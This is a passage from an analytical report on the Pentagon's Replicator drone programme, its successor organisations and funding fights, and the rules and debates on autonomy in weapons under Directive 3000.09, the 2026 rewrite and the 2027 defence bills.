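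Other sources blamed the DIU for favouring new companies, some of which had only prototypes to offer. Kumar partly confirmed this, saying that the team deliberately bet on some unproven systems, knowing that these might use up money without arriving in time. She defended those bets as a way to build up new suppliers. That is a sensible aim, but it conflicts with a promise to deliver thousands of systems by a fixed date.

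A former official told the newspaper that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority". Another said that the services bought fewer drones during the change of administration and that the DIU had to buy some itself to compensate. Politics may well have delayed the initiative by some months, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the late funding and the unfinished products both predated January 2025. Wildfires in California may also have slowed some factories, though this looks like a minor cause.

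There were technical failures too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a Navy test off California one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it. The Pentagon keeps Replicator's boats classified, so the accident is better evidence about the Navy's uncrewed fleet in general than about Replicator. Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* describes drones that had persistent faults, cost too much and did not fit into existing command systems. It also argues that Replicator failed to buy software for controlling large swarms. Replicator did hire companies to write that software, but it hired them late and they had not finished by the deadline.

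### Replicator 2

Austin made defence against small drones the focus of Replicator 2 in a memo of 27 September 2024. Eleven months later Hegseth moved Replicator 2's resources into Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a new Army-based organisation that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase on 11 January 2026.

The Congressional Research Service names one counter-drone system as a reported selection, Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700. The DroneHunter is a drone that catches other drones in a net. The operator can reuse it if it misses or brings its catch home, which makes each interception far cheaper than one with a missile. Replicator's cost argument therefore also applies to defending against drones.

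By the time of that purchase, counter-drone work had its own organisation and political support, and the Replicator name was mostly a label. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in December 2025 that counter-drone defence should be "even more robust" than the attack programmes, with the 2026 World Cup among the events to protect.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire Replicator 1 portfolio had moved from the DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body within Special Operations Command. Some insiders disliked the move because they saw Replicator as a demonstration for the whole military and feared that the other services would lose access to it. Supporters answered that special operations forces have long tried out new equipment, and that Replicator was always going to leave the DIU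 eventually.

The Pentagon also denied that Replicator had been a model for Hegseth's wider reforms. It said Replicator was one of many times the department had gone "around the existing system", whereas Hegseth wanted to change the system itself. Beck, the former DIU director, has presented the same reforms as a continuation of the DIU's work. Beck and Hegseth both want speed and volume, so the disagreement is largely about who deserves credit.

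In practice, much of Replicator carried over. "It's alive," Admiral Paparo said of it in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’*. His command was testing the concept in simulations and in live exercises, which it held outside the western Pacific to keep them private. But the size of the drones had changed. Michael said that DAWG was working with Paparo on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate programme bought small ones. The larger drones directly address the objection about range, and are probably the most useful correction to Replicator's original choices.

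One such drone is LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed. Kumar said the DIU had started work on such a drone while she was there. Shield AI, a California company, is now fitting LUCAS with its Hivemind piloting software. The emphasis on software that can run on any cheap airframe is closer to a continuation of Replicator's second batch than to a break with the program, as Defense One presents it.

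DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, told senators in March 2026 that the group puts operators and engineers side by side so that they can fix problems immediately. He pointed to Russia's Rubicon unit, which buys its own drones, develops its own tactics and trains its own operators, as a model, or at least a warning. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), he wrote that DAWG's approach "works", but did not say how many drones had been delivered.

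### The $54.6 billion request

DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much and about 55 times what Hicks had planned to spend on Replicator over two years. Only about $1 billion was in the regular budget. The other roughly $53 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority.

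Republicans had already used reconciliation to pass the July 2025 law that gave Replicator its late $500 million. The new money was part of a proposed $350 billion defence package that Congress has not passed. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that President Trump called for the package again on 12 November 2026. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that House Republicans said a week later that it had no chance of passing without matching spending cuts. Senate Republicans had not committed to it, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

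Senate appropriators have offered much less. Their bill for 2027, which is not yet law, adds $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for Task Force 401, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even if DAWG also received the $1 billion from the regular request, it would get about 7 percent of what the administration wanted. The committee also spread the money across the services, which conflicts with the Pentagon's effort to centralise drone programmes.

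The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to one-time money, arguing that manufacturers will invest only if they can expect orders every year. It adds that almost a year after the July 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed just half of the law's defence money. Defenders of reconciliation can reply that slow spending is partly intentional. DAWG would have up to five years to commit the $53 billion, so it would not have to rush into buying drones that were about to become obsolete.

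Both arguments have some force, but Replicator's history favours the appropriators. Its planners also relied on money from outside the normal yearly budget, and the timing of that money hurt them. DAWG may also be unable to manage the sum. Defense One points out that an office that handled about $226 million one year does not have the lawyers and contracting officers to handle $54.6 billion the next.

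### Drone Dominance

The largest purchases so far have come from Drone Dominance, Hegseth's programme for small one-way attack drones. The DIU runs it as a series of contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly competing companies' drones and the Pentagon buys from the winners. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first contest and plans to buy about 60,000 after the second, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The goal is more than 200,000 by 2027.

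These numbers are much larger than Replicator's, but they are orders and plans, and Replicator's deliveries fell far behind its orders. The drones are also much simpler. All 11 models that operators tested at long distance in the second contest reached 15 kilometres (about nine miles), whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first had reached 10 kilometres. That improvement within one year is impressive and supports the case for frequent competition, but nine miles is too short a range for the distances in the Pacific.

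Like Replicator, Drone Dominance involves the DIU and emphasizes quantity, but it is more open. The Pentagon publishes the winners' names, their rankings and the approximate size of the orders, all of which Hicks kept secret or released late. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because short-range drones reveal less about plans for Taiwan than long-range weapons or submarines would. But it suggests that the Pentagon could have disclosed more about Replicator's infantry drones without helping China much.

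### From a portfolio office to a command

On 1 July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would bring all uncrewed and autonomous systems under one manager who reports directly to the deputy secretary, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The direct line to the deputy resembles Hicks's role in Replicator. But Hicks left the buying to the services, whereas *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the new office takes authority away from them.

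Three months later Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He wants it to have "service-like authorities" and to both buy and use drones (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Special Operations Command already works somewhat like this, with its own budget for the equipment its forces need. Each service will also set up a component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

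A small team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, who took leave from running the DIU. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West and his deputy issued a memo on 30 November 2026 that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander and schedules initial operations for 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which was also the argument for Replicator.

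Replicator gave drones to existing units, whose soldiers learned to use them alongside their other work. Hegseth is creating new job specialties for uncrewed systems in every service, so that people can spend years becoming good at this kind of warfare. This would build expertise that Replicator did little to develop, and the specialties may outlast any particular drone.

A new combatant command with these powers needs legislation. In his memo, West tells his team to discuss the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, and adds that Hegseth can delegate authority he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law. Replicator also began with delegated authority, but it only had to speed up purchases the services were already making. The new command is supposed to take over work that the services regard as their own, and without a law the next defense secretary could return all of it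 to them.

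## Rules and arguments about autonomy in these weapons

Replicator's weapons came under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and the program had no rules of its own on what they could do without a human. Hicks signed the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each strike. Horowitz, who worked on the revision as a Pentagon official, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

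### What the directive requires

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected, although its software may find possible targets, point them out, track them and time the shot. The operator may select a particular group of targets, but a weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous because that instruction is too broad.

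| What the operator has chosen | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| One tank on a screen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A particular formation of tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Any tank of a certain model within an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Defence of a crewed ship against a missile attack, with an operator able to stop the system | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", so an officer cannot tell from the phrase how much judgment is the minimum. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone watching a parked truck can usually wait for an operator's decision. A commander can also exercise judgment before launch, by setting the area, the time limit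 and the kinds of target.

Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", a particular risk with swarms. They must also retest a weapon after changing its software. The directive's 2023 text requires them to show that a weapon's AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, and it leaves other officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

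The strictest safeguard is that an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces start using it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If developers later make a substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the kinds of target, the weapon needs a new review.

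The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

The deputy secretary can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate requirements for testing and a legal review. Hicks held that power for most of the time Replicator ran, and she had also promised thousands of systems by a fixed date.

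The public can't tell whether any Replicator weapon needed a senior review or received a waiver. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked in October 2023 whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapons, the Pentagon did not say. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. This is hard to reconcile with the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which promised that the department would be "a transparent global leader".

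### Three cases

A soldier using a loitering munition like the Switchblade 600 can pick out a tank on the video feed and order the attack, and the drone then steers itself into the target. Because the soldier chose the tank, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the soldier flew the drone by hand all the way, as Ukrainian pilots do with many first-person-view drones, the directive would probably not apply.

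The same drone would not be exempt if it had a second mode in which it searched an area and attacked any tank it recognised. The exemption covers only weapons with no mode "in which they are intended to function as" autonomous weapons. A software update that added such a mode could therefore mean that a previously exempt weapon needs senior approval.

Because of the word "intended", a drone may be technically able to choose its own targets but still count as semi-autonomous if its users' training and tactics rule that out. The directive already treats some homing missiles this way. They find their target after launch but count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. That is reasonable for a missile that flies for a minute, but a drone that loiters for half an hour gives other vehicles much more time to drive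 into view. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to replacing them, and this gap between what a weapon can do and what its users intend would be a good place to start.

Replicator's scout drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100, are unarmed, so the directive does not cover them, however autonomous they are. That exemption is sensible as long as a soldier reviews the images and decides what to do. But suppose the scout's software identifies a truck as a missile launcher and sends its location straight to an armed drone, which attacks. The two drones have then selected and engaged a target without a human, even though the scout is unarmed and the armed drone only attacked the location it was sent.

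*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a separate weapon system. Current rules may already cover the software and weapon together, since the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system, but an explicit rule would leave less room for dispute. It would not settle how much thought a human must give each target. An officer who has three seconds to approve each target on a software-generated list has still formally selected every target. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision.

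An armed swarm is the most difficult case. Suppose an operator assigns 20 drones to five specific landing ships, and jamming then cuts their link to the operator. The enemy shoots down three drones, and the others take over their targets. The operator chose all five ships, so the swarm is arguably still semi-autonomous. If a sixth ship appears and the swarm attacks it, the swarm has selected a target itself. A swarm designed to do that needs senior review whether or not its link is working.

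Under the 2012 version of the directive, an uncrewed semi-autonomous system that lost its link could not attack anything that a human had not already selected. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links. Its general rule is that a weapon must stop or get more input from its operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. Without a link, it can only stop. But if the commander intended the swarm to keep hunting after losing contact, continuing is within those limits. The swarm's behaviour then depends on what the reviewers approved and what the commander decided before launch, neither of which outsiders can see.

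### The 2026 rewrite

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and told it to review the policy every year after that. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026).

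It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a new version would change. Yearly reviews are a good idea because the technology changed a great deal between the 2012 and 2023 versions. The purpose of this rewrite is a concern, because NSPM-11 is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and senior review is the obvious candidate for removal.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, quoted that phrase in a letter to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) asked six questions:

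- How would the new version prevent friendly fire?
- Had the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries would use accidents to undermine American access to allied territory?
- How would it balance speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates the weapons?
- What would protect civilians in host countries?
- Had allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory?
- Who was working to limit civilian harm, and did the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for this?

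Gallego's argument is mainly strategic, so it should also appeal to people who have no moral objection to autonomous weapons. If an accident killed an ally's citizens, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in that country, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily tested drone into causing such an accident. This risk is especially serious in the Pacific, where short-range drones may have to launch from allied islands. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

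### The 2027 defence bill

Two days before Gallego's letter, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules as part of the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives more detail on what it involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system. The system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses and forbid using AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch.

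The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and another part of the bill would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The committee's most important change may be to write the existing review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer remove it by rewriting the directive.

The supervision rules would be hard to apply to a swarm beyond radio contact, because nobody could take manual control of the drones. A strict reading of the Senate's text would forbid sending armed swarms into heavy jamming unless they stopped attacking when the link failed. A looser reading would require only controls that work while the link does, so the text would add little when the link fails, which is when supervision matters most.

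*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's amendment as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The amendment does not remove the difficulty of keeping weapons under human control, because a commander can be fully responsible for a weapon that she can't control after launch, as with many missiles today.

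Enforcement is also a weak point, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work as expected, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version is less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the details to the Pentagon.

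Neither version had become law by mid-November. A Senate vote to begin debate on the committee's bill failed on 14 July, and the House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The dispute had little to do with autonomy. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats objected to the war in Iran, and that House Republicans had attached a bill requiring stricter voter identification.

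In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House defense bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include limits on military AI in the final text. As late as 12 November, Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Such delays are fairly normal, since defense bills have on average become law 45 days into the fiscal year, around mid-November.

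### The arguments over autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The review appeared six months before Replicator's launch, so it criticised the policy, not the drones. The organisation helped found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

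If a swarm sank a passenger ferry by mistake, it could be hard to hold anyone accountable. The commander would not have chosen the ferry, the programmers would have written the software years earlier, and a war-crimes prosecutor would usually have to prove intent or recklessness. The Pentagon says that people who authorise or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, whatever the software does. That works well when a commander was careless, but poorly when everybody followed the procedures and the weapon still attacked the wrong ship. An ordinary missile can also hit the wrong ship, but an error in target-selection software may be much harder to trace, which is a strong argument for the records that the Senate committee wants.

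The ferry also illustrates the risk to civilians. China has used civilian ferries in landing exercises, so the same ship might carry troops one day and families the next. A camera could identify the ship correctly without showing who was on board. Defenders of autonomy can reply that warships are much easier to recognise than fighters in a city. Horowitz's point that the directive "lays out requirements" is also partly persuasive, since reviewers must consider the risk to non-targets. These replies support autonomous attacks on warships in open water, but not on every vessel in the Taiwan Strait. The directive allows the Pentagon to make that distinction but doesn't require it to. It also doesn't rule out autonomous weapons that target people, which campaigners particularly want to ban.

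Critics also fear that weapons used under supervision will gradually come to be used without it. Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and that the military had safely used autonomy for decades in defences such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Her first point is correct, since Replicator includes scout drones. The comparison with Phalanx is less convincing, because the directive exempts supervised defences of that kind from senior review, but not autonomous weapons that go out to attack.

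Jamming makes the drift more likely, because it favours drones that can attack without a link. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon as an unreviewed autonomous one without specific approval, which is a real safeguard in peacetime. In a war over Taiwan, however, the military need would be urgent and the deputy secretary could waive the review. Of the critics' concerns, this drift has the strongest support in the directive's text. The approved mission of the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent quotes, covers speed, scale and cost but does not mention human judgment, although the directive applies to every command.

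The last concern is an arms race. China was interested in autonomous weapons before Replicator, since its government's 2019 defence white paper already described "intelligent warfare" as being on the horizon. It is harder to know whether Replicator made China move faster. Replicator's defenders can't easily rule this out, because Hicks wanted Beijing to notice the programme and change its plans, and those changes could have included buying more drones as well as being more cautious about invading Taiwan.

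Defenders argue more convincingly that China would have kept building drones even if the United States had held back. That is probably true, given how far ahead China's factories already were. But it supports buying drones in large numbers much more than it supports loosening the rules on what they may attack. The United States can build thousands of drones and still require a human to choose their targets, though it would lose some drones to jamming as a result.

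### The talks at the United Nations

International rules could in theory reduce the pressure on both countries. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement and report to the convention's 2026 review conference, without deciding whether the result would be binding. The United States has long argued that the existing law of war covers these weapons. In 2023 it promoted a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI instead of a new treaty.

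The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object. Campaigners against landmines did this in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting treaty.
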